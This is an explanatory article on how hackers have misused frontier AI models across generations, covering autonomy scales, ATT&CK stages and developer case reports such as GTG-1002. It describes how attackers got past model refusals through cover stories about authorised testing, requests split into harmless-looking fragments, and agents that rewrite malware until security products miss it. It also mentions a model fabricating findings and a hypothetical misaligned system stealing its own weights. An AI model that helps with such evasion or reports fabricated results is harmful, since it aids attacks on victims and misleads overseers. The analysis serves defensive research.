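# Documented misuse of frontier AI models across successive generations

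## Misuse, model generations and the stages of a cyberattack

Misuse of an AI model means a person or group deliberately using it to cause harm. People have misused general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for hacking, fraud, propaganda, surveillance and weapons work. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier models, and developers now replace them every few months. AI companies, security firms and governments have published accounts of misuse since about 2024. These organizations had very different views of what happened, and the models involved differed considerably in capability, so both differences need explaining before the accounts can be compared.

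### Misuse, misalignment and accident

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) sorts the harms of AI by who, if anyone, has bad intent. Misuse occurs when a user instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker gets its help attacking critical infrastructure. Misalignment occurs when the model knowingly acts against what its developer intended, for instance by giving a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong. Mistakes involve no bad intent, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. A fourth category, structural risks, covers harms that arise between many people and systems with no single one at fault.

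The definition of misuse here is slightly wider than DeepMind's because it does not depend on the developer's wishes. A government that built its own model to track dissidents would be misusing it. Misuse and misalignment can also overlap. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help steal its own parameters, which would be both.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning a model with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse of future, generally intelligent systems, though they think techniques without this drawback are possible in principle. A system that reliably does what people ask is also useful to people who ask for terrible things. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but refusal depends on the model recognising that a request is harmful.

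Misuse is often hard to recognize because it depends on the user's purpose, which their words may not reveal. A student in a security competition and an intruder may ask the same question about breaking into a server, but only the intruder's is misuse. A user can also produce a dangerous program without intending to. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an analysis of accounts that Anthropic banned, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) imagine a beginner who plays with a coding tool and ends up with a working attack program that can spread by itself. They would still want their risk score to flag that person. Under the definition used here, this is an accident rather than misuse, at least until somebody releases the program on purpose.

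### From chatbots to teams of agents

A model generation is the set of models released at about the same level of capability, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and comparable models from mid-2025. For attackers, the biggest change between generations has been how much of the work a model can carry out rather than just describe.

The typical AI product of 2023 and 2024 was a chatbot built on a model such as GPT-4 (March 2023), Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) or GPT-4o (May 2024). An attacker could ask it for a deceptive email or a piece of code, but had to copy the code out, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the use of AI in 2024 as technical support, which fits what these products allowed.

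An agent is a model that runs tools and takes many steps in a row towards a goal. The model itself only produces text. Scaffolding, which is the code, tools and stored instructions that people build around the model, turns it into an agent. The scaffolding gives the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model outputs a request, such as to open a file or run a command. The scaffolding carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and prompts the model for the next step. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or a person stops it.

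Such agents reached ordinary programmers in 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a limited preview of Claude Code on 24 February (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). The company described a collaborator that could search code, edit files, run tests and use command-line tools (quoted in The American Bazaar). Claude Sonnet 4 followed in May and OpenAI's GPT-5 in August. Many of the programs intruders use also run from the command line, so an agent that could run a programmer's tests could also run a network scanner. By August, Anthropic (2025) had reported that criminals had gone from asking for advice on attacks to having the agent carry them out.

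In 2026 the agents began to work in teams. On 5 February, *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) described a new feature of Claude Code in which a lead agent divides a job among other agents that work in parallel. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out the same month. Claude Mythos Preview followed in early April, but only for a restricted group of users. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic later released its successor as Claude Mythos 5 and as Claude Fable 5, a public version with tighter limits on what users can do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists two later versions, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

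METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the change. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times human experts on tasks in software, machine learning and security. It then estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and an agent usually finishes them several times faster than the experts did.

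METR's figures for early 2025 were 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR put the best public models at about 12 hours for February and March 2026, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 61 hours. METR had moved to a larger set of tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough. In May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

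The 12-hour figure assumes a success rate of only 50 percent, and at 80 percent it falls to about an hour and a half. This matters less for a criminal who is probing ten thousand companies for one weakness, and can tolerate many failures, than for one already inside a monitored network, where a single clumsy command can set off an alarm.

The years show what had newly become possible, but they don't reliably show what a given attacker used. Old models stay in circulation, especially open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run privately. In June 2025 Google found experimental malware that used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from the year before. Scaffolding, the code around a model, also improves separately from models. The same model can be a chatbot for one user and an agent for another, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that anyone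 can now download ready-made scaffolding for attacks. A more serious attack in a later year may therefore be partly due to a better model, better scaffolding, or both.

### The stages of an attack

A cyberattack proceeds in stages, and a model may be good at some of them and useless at others. The usual terms for these stages come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's goals. Examples given by the security company Palo Alto Networks include getting into the network, avoiding detection and stealing data.

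Brackwell Freight, an invented company, has two hundred staff, an online booking system and a customer database. An intruder wants to steal the database, lock the company's servers and demand a ransom.

| Stage | What a human intruder does | What a model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Reads Brackwell's website and staff profiles and lists its internet-facing systems | Collect and sort the same public information in minutes |
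| Resource development | Rents servers and buys or writes malicious software | Write and debug the software |
| Initial access | Tricks an accounts clerk with an email, or exploits an unrepaired flaw | Draft the email in the clerk's own language, or look for the flaw |
| Execution | Gets the malicious software to run on the clerk's computer | Adapt the software to that computer |
| Persistence | Prepares a way back in, in case the clerk restarts or changes password | Set up the way back and check that it still works |
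| Privilege escalation | Turns the clerk's limited access into an administrator's | Read the computer's settings and pick out a weakness |
| Stealth | Makes the activity look like ordinary office traffic | Rewrite the software when a security product recognises it |
| Defence impairment | Weakens the security products that might raise an alarm | Work out which products Brackwell uses and how they might fail |
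| Credential access | Steals account names and passwords | Search through files for them and sort what turns up |
| Discovery | Finds out which other computers and accounts exist | Turn pages of raw output into a map of the network |
| Lateral movement | Spreads from the clerk's computer to the booking server | Choose the next computer and try to reach it |
| Collection | Gathers customer records and contracts | Read thousands of documents and select the valuable ones |
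| Command and control | Sends instructions to the captured computers from outside | Write the control program, or decide on the instructions |
| Exfiltration | Copies the data out of the network | Package the data and manage the transfer |
| Impact | Locks the servers and demands money | Write the demand and suggest a sum from Brackwell's accounts |

F5's *What Is MITRE ATT&CK®?* notes that an attack doesn't have to use every tactic or follow the order of the columns. A thief who only wanted the customer records would leave Brackwell's servers running, and one who had bought a clerk's password could skip the email.

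MITRE's catalogue had 14 tactics for company networks until April 2026, when MITRE split "defense evasion" into stealth and defence impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). A study's count of tactics therefore depends on which version it used, and Guru and colleagues used the older one. In their data, attackers used Claude far more to prepare tools and hide them than to move around inside a network, so Claude's help was spread unevenly across the fifteen rows above.

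A list of techniques also doesn't show whether a person or a model directed the attack. If a model types the commands at Brackwell, the list is the same whether a person or the model chose each step. Guru and colleagues encountered this problem with the highest-risk attacker they had seen. Its range of techniques looked much like that of dozens of medium-risk attackers, but it differed in how it had used an agent to chain the steps together. In June 2026 they complained that ATT&CK had no entry for an AI system directing an attack by itself. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced new techniques that involve AI and lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems among its campaigns.

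### Who can see misuse

Suppose that Brackwell's intruder used Claude to write the email and the malicious software. Anthropic, as the developer, has the requests and Claude's answers. If Claude was working as an agent, Anthropic also has the commands it ran and their results. These records, called provider telemetry, can be very revealing. Google reports that an Iranian state-backed group asked Gemini for help with a script containing the address of the group's own control server and an encryption key, and that it used both to disrupt the campaign.

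But Anthropic may never learn whether the clerk opened the email. It also can't follow an intruder who switches to a competitor's model, or to an open-weight model on a private machine. And developers publish only some of what they see. Anthropic calls the cases in its 2026 report its most notable and novel, and says they are not typical. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because the records were detailed enough to classify. Such cases are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens, but they reveal little about how common it is.

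Brackwell, on the receiving end of the attack, sees an email, some unfamiliar files, entries in its logs and a ransom note. It knows exactly what it lost but will usually have no idea whether a model was involved, since good prose and working code look much the same whether a person or a model wrote them. Occasionally the traces are clearer. In 2025 Google examined malware that Russian state hackers had used against Ukraine and found written instructions to an open-weight model inside the program, so investigators could read the prompts without the model developer's help.

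If Brackwell hires an incident-response firm, a company that investigates break-ins, the firm can compare the traces left at Brackwell with those from other clients. This gives a wider view, but only of victims who noticed the attack and called for help. Security companies also learn from tracking known groups; CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report, for example, draws on 281 named adversaries, according to VentureBeat. An analyst still has to infer the use of AI from traces or from what the attackers accidentally reveal before calling one of these groups' operations "AI-enabled".

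Governments depend largely on what others tell them, apart from what their intelligence services find and mostly keep secret. The law requires some victims to report a breach, but others prefer to keep quiet. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which leaves much to the company's judgement. An incident can also be counted twice if it is reported under different names. Ukraine's computer emergency team had reported the malware with the embedded prompts as LAMEHUG, while Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL.

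### Two questions

More reports and larger attacks would not be enough to show that the harms of misuse grow from one model generation to the next, because the number of users has also grown and developers have become better at catching offenders. Guru and colleagues found a larger share of higher-risk accounts in the second half of their year of data than in the first, but they allow that improved detection may have contributed. Ideally, researchers would measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Nobody can rerun the attack on Brackwell without the model, so the evidence for uplift has to be indirect.

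The other question is whether AI is becoming the primary actor in these attacks. A model is an assistant if it advises or writes code, and an operator if it carries out steps that a human chose. It would be the primary actor if it chose and carried out most of the steps itself. Anthropic writes that in most of the operations in its 2026 report, AI did the work directly or coordinated it, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Whether the model was an operator or the primary actor depends on who made the decisions between those two points, and a person may have written many of them into the scaffolding before the attack began.

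## What it would mean for AI to be the primary actor

Calling AI the primary actor in an attack may mean that it ran most of the commands, made most of the decisions or replaced most of the human labour. It may also mean that the attacker would have achieved far less without it. An attack can score high on some of these measures and low on others. The best-known figure, 80 to 90 percent for a spying campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, measures only the share of the work that Claude carried out. People still picked the targets, reviewed the findings and approved further steps, according to *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* by the policy institute IAPS. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered outsiders' doubts about the figure.

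### Acting without choosing

Software was attacking computers without human direction long before language models existed. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm spread through a flaw in Windows to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. On each infected computer, the worm locked the files for ransom, searched for other computers with the same flaw and copied itself onto them. WannaCry used no AI, but it carried out almost all of the attack's actions itself.

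It also could not adapt. Each copy first tried to contact a particular web address and shut down if it got an answer. After a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, found the address in the code and registered it, most new copies shut down. A human intruder would have noticed the change and tried another approach.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes this as the difference between automation and autonomy, a distinction familiar in robotics. A factory robot that repeats the same weld is automated, while an autonomous system can adapt to situations its designers never programmed. In security, an older website scanner crawls every page and flags whatever matches its list of known flaws, whereas an AI agent can decide which pages look promising, write a test for them and interpret the result. A script can branch too, for example by trying a second password if the first one fails,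 but its author had to think of that branch beforehand. To be the primary actor, an AI would have to choose steps that nobody had written down, based on what it found along the way.

### Four measures of one attack

Suppose that the intruder at Brackwell Freight, the invented company, used an AI agent. The attack took 2,000 commands, of which the agent ran 1,800. It also involved ten major decisions, and the intruder made eight of them:

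- to attack Brackwell
- to get in by email rather than through an unrepaired flaw
- to write to the accounts clerk
- to copy the customer database
- to ignore the contracts
- to lock the servers on a Friday night
- to demand $400,000
- to settle for $150,000

The agent made the other two decisions, choosing which computer to try after the clerk's and which stolen password to use on the booking server.

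Intruders had scripts long before they had agents. Suppose ordinary scripts would have run 1,500 of the agent's 1,800 commands, so the agent added 300. Suppose also that the intruder worked for 10 hours with the agent and would have worked for 40 with scripts alone.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions | 1,800 of 2,000 commands | 90% |
| Share of major decisions | 2 of 10 decisions | 20% |
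| Human labour replaced | 30 of 40 hours | 75% |
| Actions added beyond ordinary scripts | 300 of 2,000 commands | 15% |

The share of decisions is closest to what people usually mean by a primary actor, but it is the hardest to count. The agent made hundreds of small choices, such as which folder to open first, and an analyst who included those would put its share far above 20 percent. One workable rule is to count a decision only if a different choice would probably have changed the victim, the loss or the outcome. Even then, some decisions matter more than others, as choosing Brackwell mattered more than choosing a password.

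An analyst also has to decide whether to attribute choices that a person wrote into the scaffolding to that person or to the model. Anthropic describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malicious software and, if so, rewrote the software until it was no longer detected. The operators stepped in mostly to refine the instructions for this process. It seems fairest to count the operators' rule that detected software should be rewritten as a human decision, and the individual code changes, which Claude chose, as the model's.

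Labour is easier to count in principle, but investigators rarely know how long the attacker would have needed without AI. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, by Palo Alto Networks' incident-response team, Unit 42, describes a ransomware attack on a scale that would normally take human operators around two weeks. That figure is an expert's estimate of the time humans would need, and it doesn't show how many hours the attacker spent supervising the agents. At Brackwell, a script could have run 1,500 of the commands in minutes. Most of the saving came from the other 300, which no script could have run because each one needed somebody to read the last result and work out what to try next.

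The fourth row of the table is a crude measure of uplift, and it depends on which older model is used for comparison. If an older model could have handled 250 of the 300 extra commands, the newer model added only 50. But if one of those 50 gave access to the booking server by a route the intruder could not have found alone, the theft would not have happened without the newer model. Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth rather than by the number of commands, which avoids this problem but relies more on the analyst's judgement.

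### Published autonomy scales

Several researchers and security companies have published scales that could be used to grade AI's role in an attack. Two of these scales draw on the car industry's six levels of self-driving.

On Mayoral-Vilches's scale, Level 0 is a person with no tools, which hardly exists in practice, and Level 1 is a person who uses tools but makes every decision. At Level 2, an AI system suggests a plan and a person carries it out. A Level 3 system can complete whole attack sequences in well-defined situations but needs a person when something unexpected happens. Level 4 adds mitigation, meaning countermeasures against the flaws the system finds, and a Level 5 system would handle every task in all conditions without human help. This scale suits professional testers, whose clients hire them to find flaws that need fixing. Criminals have no reason to fix flaws, so an attacker's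 agent could become far more independent without meeting the requirements of Level 4.

*COAST*, from the Dutch security company Securify, defines its levels by who decides what to do next and what triggers human involvement. At CL0, a person starts every action. At CL1, the tool follows rules a person wrote in advance for one type of operation, and at CL2 the rules cover a chain of different operations. A CL3 system reasons about which of its tools to use and in what order, and a CL4 system can also write new tools to use against the target. Both pause for a person's approval before high-impact actions. A CL5 system needs no approval, though a person still sets its goal and limits.

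WannaCry would be at CL2, since it ran a fixed chain of operations on every computer it found. The agent at Brackwell would be at CL3, or at CL4 if it had written its own attack tools. This makes Securify's scale the most useful one for separating worms from agents. A single level can still hide differences between phases of an attack, because an attacker may let an agent run freely during reconnaissance and then approve every command inside the victim's network. Securify recommends setting a separate level for each phase of a security test, and an analyst could grade a real attack the same way.

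Two other scales come from companies that track attackers. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* defines five levels. The first four are experiments, AI as an aid to familiar work, AI as part of the attack itself, and agents that plan several steps under human supervision. At the fifth, agents would manage whole campaigns without human oversight. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* defines three categories. In an AI-generated attack, a model produces something like an email or a program, and a person takes over from there. In an AI-augmented attack, a model adds to an existing capability while the attack is running. In an AI-orchestrated attack, a person sets the goal and an agent carries out the steps.

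The scales match only roughly:

| AI's role | Mayoral-Vilches | Securify | Recorded Future | Sophos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: software follows rules that a person wrote | Level 1 | CL1 or CL2 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Gives advice or writes code | Level 2 | CL0 | Level 2 | AI-generated |
| Carries out steps, with a person involved at important points | Level 3 or 4 | CL3 or CL4 | Level 3 or 4 | AI-augmented or AI-orchestrated |
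| Pursues a goal with no human approval | Level 5 | CL5 | Level 5 | AI-orchestrated |

These differences can explain some apparent disagreements about the facts. Sophos puts GTG-1002 in its top category and calls it the fullest documented example. Recorded Future puts the same campaign at Level 4, notes that it is highly contested, and finds no verified case at Level 5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, states that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system conducting an end-to-end attack in the real world. All three can be right, because Sophos's top category allows a person to set the direction, while the other two reserve their highest description for attacks without human involvement.

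The level numbers are even less comparable. Level 3 on Recorded Future's scale includes LAMEHUG, the malware with the embedded prompts. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, numbers its levels in the opposite direction, so 1 means the system is fully autonomous and 3 means a person chooses whether to follow its suggestion. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) placed 39 of 47 offensive research systems at its own Level 3 and found that such systems largely run without human approval.

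That last result also describes what researchers have built, which may differ from what attackers do. Securify separates a tool's capability level, the most autonomy it could exercise, from its operational level, the autonomy someone actually gives it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between an agent's autonomy (how far it acts without its user) and its capability (how well it performs on tests). An agent can run unsupervised for days and achieve nothing, or be very capable and still wait for permission at every step. METR's time horizons measure the length of task an agent can complete, so they don't show how much autonomy criminals give it.

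### Autonomy and severity

Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate axes. Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but the severity of an attack depends on many other things, such as whose data the attacker reaches. In several of the most serious compromises in its 2026 report, a person directed every step. Securify makes the same point about security tools, since someone who types a single destructive command by hand is at CL0 and can still cause a catastrophe.

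Unit 42 investigated a 2026 campaign in which a Chinese-speaking attacker did more damage by hand than with an autonomous AI agent. The agent, built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, looked for vulnerable systems and tried to break into them, but Unit 42 found no successful break-ins from this. Working by hand, the attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on eleven other systems. There were also signs that the attacker had used OpenAI's Codex in the folders where the attack programs were developed, but the chat records were missing. If the attacker did use Codex there, AI may have contributed more to the harm as an assistant than as an autonomous agent.

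Autonomy can, however, increase the total harm across many attacks even if it makes no single attack worse. Anthropic argues that it lowers the attacker's costs and leaves the potential payoff largely unchanged, so that targets that were once unprofitable become worth attacking. If attacks on small haulage firms earn $3,000 each on average, including the many that earn nothing, an attacker would lose money by spending $5,000 on skilled labour for each one but would make money by spending $500.

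*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that fears about autonomous attacks are understandable but misplaced, because the urgent problem is that AI makes existing methods faster, cheaper and more accessible. This is a good reason not to treat autonomy as a measure of danger, but the two concerns are harder to separate than CSIS suggests. Human labour is one of the main costs of an attack, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes full automation as a way to remove that bottleneck. Greater autonomy could therefore be one reason ordinary attacks get cheaper.

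### What would establish a shift

The most direct evidence would be logs in which the model chose its next step because of the last result. Unit 42 has such a log because the DeepSeek agent accidentally exposed its owner's files to the internet by starting a file server in the wrong folder. In a session from 7 May 2026, the agent found 84 installations of one product and identified a vulnerable one, but the attack failed because of how that installation was configured. The agent then wrote that the product was not worth pursuing, compared ten other families of software, and switched to a more widely used one. It later noticed that its new method needed a form without a login. The forms it had found all required one, so it looked for other targets.

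Nobody would have had to foresee those particular obstacles, so this is much better evidence of adaptive choice than any number of commands. However, the operator may have sent instructions after the initial task, even though Unit 42 could not recover any. Investigators could test the agent further in a laboratory by changing the results it receives. If they removed the login from the first form and the agent still moved on, its apparent reasoning would be weaker evidence of adaptive choice.

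Developers could look for the same pattern across many accounts. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic is developing ways to detect long autonomous runs and changes of direction the model chooses. Outside investigators could use the four audit levels that come with Securify's scale, which grade how fully someone could reconstruct an autonomous system's reasoning and actions. The levels are meant for legitimate security work, but they would also suit the evidence in a criminal case.

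Counting human interventions would show how much direction the model needed. *Defining AI Agents* recommends that tests of autonomy record how much user involvement an agent asks for, as well as whether it succeeds. For a real attack, the count should include new instructions, corrections and approvals. It should be reported with the attack's duration, because ten interventions in an hour suggest closer human direction than ten in a week.

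Interventions can also be easy to miss. The company XBOW described its AI penetration tester, which looks for security flaws with the owners' permission, as fully autonomous. But Mayoral-Vilches, who develops a competing system, points out that XBOW's security team reviewed the findings before submitting them. Under Mayoral-Vilches's definition, a system is not fully autonomous if a person can veto any of its actions. That seems too strict when a criminal repeatedly approves actions without reading them. Recording how often the person rejected or changed what the model proposed would be more informative.

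An attack can run with little human intervention without a model making any decisions, as the WannaCry worm did. Among the most autonomous operations, Anthropic's 2026 report describes teams of agents that attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal supervision, and scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens with no human involvement. An ordinary script on a timer can renew a token, so those jobs are weak evidence that AI played a larger role, unless a model was deciding what to do when something went wrong. Anthropic also says that people remained heavily involved in making money from the results.

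To show that the role had changed, researchers would need to compare the same attackers before and after they adopted AI or moved to a newer model. The rise in higher-risk accounts that Guru and colleagues found doesn't establish such a change, because the accounts in the second half of the year they studied may have belonged to different people from those in the first. A model release would allow a better comparison if a group kept its scaffolding and changed only the model. A developer with records from both periods could then check whether people intervened less often per victim and whether the model began to make decisions that people had made before. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the attackers would have gained experience in the meantime and some victims would have improved their defences.

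Investigators also need to check the developer's records against what happened to the victims. IAPS notes that in GTG-1002 Claude sometimes overstated its findings or fabricated data, so a model's report of a successful break-in may be false. A victim's logs can confirm that an intruder got in and took something, and matching times could connect those events to the model's commands. An attacker's claims are much weaker evidence. In the ransomware case that Unit 42 estimated at two weeks of human work, the attacker mentioned frontier models and agents while negotiating the ransom, and had an obvious reason to sound formidable.

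Independent confirmation is uncommon. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker of attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected, had recorded 289 by 17 November. Only 57 had reports from two or more independent publishers, and two news organisations can count as independent publishers even if neither has seen the victim's logs.

The tracker also sorts its 289 cases by AI's role. AI ran on its own in 25, was semi-autonomous in 67, and assisted a human in the other 197. These figures cover only attacks that somebody noticed, linked to AI and wrote up, so they don't measure what share of all intrusions AI carries out. Estimating a share would require a known total, such as every intrusion that one incident-response firm handled in a year. Unit 42 drew on hundreds of such engagements for its 2026 incident-response report, and coding each one for AI's role would be enough to start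 with.

A rate and a count can grow by different amounts. If a firm found that a model had chosen steps in 20 of 400 intrusions one year and in 60 of 600 the next, the count would have tripled, but the rate would have doubled, from 5 to 10 percent. The coders should work from written definitions and shouldn't know what the researchers hope to find. Two people should code each case separately, with dates and model names removed, because a coder who knows an attack happened in 2026 may expect to see an agent behind it.

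They would also need a way to record that AI's role is unknown. The codebook of EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, has coders enter "not available" when information is missing. For many intrusions, that would be the only honest entry. If better logging cut the share of unknown cases from 70 percent to 40 percent from one year to the next, the share with a confirmed AI role could rise sharply even if attackers did nothing differently.

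## Developers' reports of cyberattacks, 2024 to 2025

AI developers began publishing cases of hackers using their models in February 2024. That month OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed the accounts of five groups linked to governments, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models to look up public information, translate documents, fix code and draft text for deceptive emails. Microsoft had not yet seen AI produce a new kind of attack. In January 2025 Google reported that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had tried Gemini, Iranian groups most of all, and that it had saved them time without giving them new abilities.

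### Faster versions of old methods

The pattern had hardly changed by June 2025, when OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a Russian-speaking developer who hid malware in a fake copy of a tool for video-game players. The malware could steal passwords and give an attacker remote access. The developer used a new ChatGPT account for each small improvement to the code, which made it harder to see the whole project from any one account. But they also pasted crash reports into ChatGPT, which gave OpenAI a view of the systems controlling the malware. OpenAI considered none of this particularly new and saw no sign that the malware had spread widely.

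OpenAI also banned accounts linked to two Chinese hacking groups, Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda. The users mostly wanted help with scripts and system settings, or public information about US military technology. One hacker with apparent ties to the Chinese state was researching how to automate security testing by giving a model the results of a network scan, running the command it suggested and feeding the output back in, which is the basic loop of an agent. This was months before the campaign that made the idea famous. OpenAI didn't report whether the hacker got it to work.

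OpenAI's October update, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), described three hacking cases. In the first, ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking group's direct requests for malware, so the group asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. The second involved Korean-language accounts whose activity overlapped with a known campaign against diplomatic missions in South Korea, though OpenAI found no evidence that its models had written the malware used in that campaign.

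In the third, Chinese-language users wrote deceptive emails aimed at Taiwan's chip industry, American universities and critics of the Chinese government. They discussed encryption in detail with ChatGPT, but protected their malware's messages with a single fixed key. They also left implausible contact details in their email signatures. OpenAI concluded that they had gained "incremental efficiency" but no new offensive capability.

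That conclusion covers only whether OpenAI's models gave attackers anything they could not have found in public sources. An attacker who becomes able to write convincing emails in Japanese gains nothing by that test, but may still reach many more victims. The attackers in these cases also used ChatGPT's answers elsewhere, where OpenAI could not see what happened, so its finding concerns AI as an assistant. By the time OpenAI published it, another group had used a competitor's agent to attack about 30 organisations.

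### Extortion and ransomware in August 2025

In March 2025 attackers who used Claude were still copying text out of a chatbot to build malware and deceptive emails, according to Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team. Klein told CyberScoop (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*) that once Claude Code came out, attackers used it to write scripts and code faster. By the summer, one of them was using it to operate inside victims' networks.

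Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, calls this criminal GTG-2002. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data Claude had copied from the victims, rather than locking their files as a ransomware gang would. In the ransom notes, the criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic's summary of the case mentions occasional demands above $500,000. Anthropic gave no figure for what the victims paid.

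Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords inside the networks and disguised malware to evade security software. It then sorted the stolen records, which included social security numbers, patient information and export-controlled documents. For each victim, it planned several ways to profit from the data: blackmailing the organisation, selling the records to other criminals, or extorting the individuals named in them.

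According to Anthropic, Claude decided how to get into a network, which data to take and how to word the threats, and it analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom. Setting the ransom was one of the intruder's major decisions at Brackwell Freight. However, GTG-2002 had given Claude a file of standing instructions with preferred methods, rules for prioritising targets and a cover story about authorised security tests. Anthropic published only simulated versions of this file and of Claude's output, so outsiders can't tell how many of the choices attributed to Claude were the criminal's.

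Anthropic's descriptions of the human role are hard to reconcile. In August, Klein said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. In November, when presenting a newer case as a step beyond this one, the company wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop". Both descriptions can be loosely true if Claude carried out every stage under a person's direction. Claude would then be an operator that also made a few of the most important decisions.

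In the other prominent case in August, a seller in the UK, GTG-5004, used Claude to develop ransomware and advertised it on criminal forums. The case involved no autonomous attack. The basic program cost $400, a kit with a console for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from security software cost $1,200. Anthropic described the seller as having only basic coding skills. Its investigators believed the seller could not have written the encryption, or fixed it when it failed, without Claude.

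If the investigators are right, this is stronger evidence of uplift than anything in OpenAI's reports, because someone who could not have made a working product without Claude was selling one. But they seem to have judged the seller's skill largely from the requests to Claude, and a competent programmer who delegates everything might make much the same requests. They also gave no number of buyers or victims. The first advertisement they show dates from 17 January 2025, more than a month before Anthropic released Claude Code, so this kind of help didn't depend on agents.

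An attacker whom Anthropic believed to be Chinese used Claude for advice, programming and analysis during a nine-month campaign against targets in Vietnam. Claude helped with 12 of the 14 attack tactics then in MITRE's catalogue. The attacker appears to have broken into major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems.

AI developers can rarely track code once it leaves their platform, but Anthropic did so in one case. Malware that Claude had written for a Russian-speaking developer appeared within two hours on VirusTotal, a public website for checking suspicious files. The uploads came from Russia, Ukraine and the UK. Victims may have submitted the files, but malware authors also upload their own work to see which security products detect it.

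Anthropic's encounter with a North Korean group shows how hard it is to judge uplift from such reports. The group, which infects software developers through fake job interviews, created four Claude accounts in October 2024. Anthropic's automated systems banned two before the group had sent any prompts from them, and the group abandoned the other two. It still went on to develop new malware and compromise more than 140 victims, so it evidently didn't need Claude, though it may have switched to another company's model.

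### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code and spent ten days tracing it, banning the accounts involved as it found them. It published the results on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

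The attackers built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. The framework recorded progress, so an attack could resume days later without anyone reconstructing what had happened. Most of the tools were free programs that professional security testers use. The attackers' own engineering work was mainly connecting these tools to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software.

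Anthropic describes a similar division of labour at most stages, with long stretches of work by Claude and a brief human review:

| Stage | Claude's work | People's work |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Very little | Chose each target and entered it into the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Reviewed the results |
| Breaking in | Found a flaw, then wrote and tested an attack on it (1 to 4 hours in Anthropic's example) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2 to 10 minutes) |
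| Spreading | Collected passwords and other credentials and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed them and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| Stealing data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value (2 to 6 hours) | Approved what to take (5 to 20 minutes) |
| Keeping records | Documented every stage | Used the records to hand work from one operator to another |

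The human checks could come late. In the example of data theft, Claude logged into a database with stolen credentials, identified the most powerful accounts, created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results. A person reviewed its report and approved the final selection only after these steps, too late to prevent any mistakes Claude might have made inside the victim's network.

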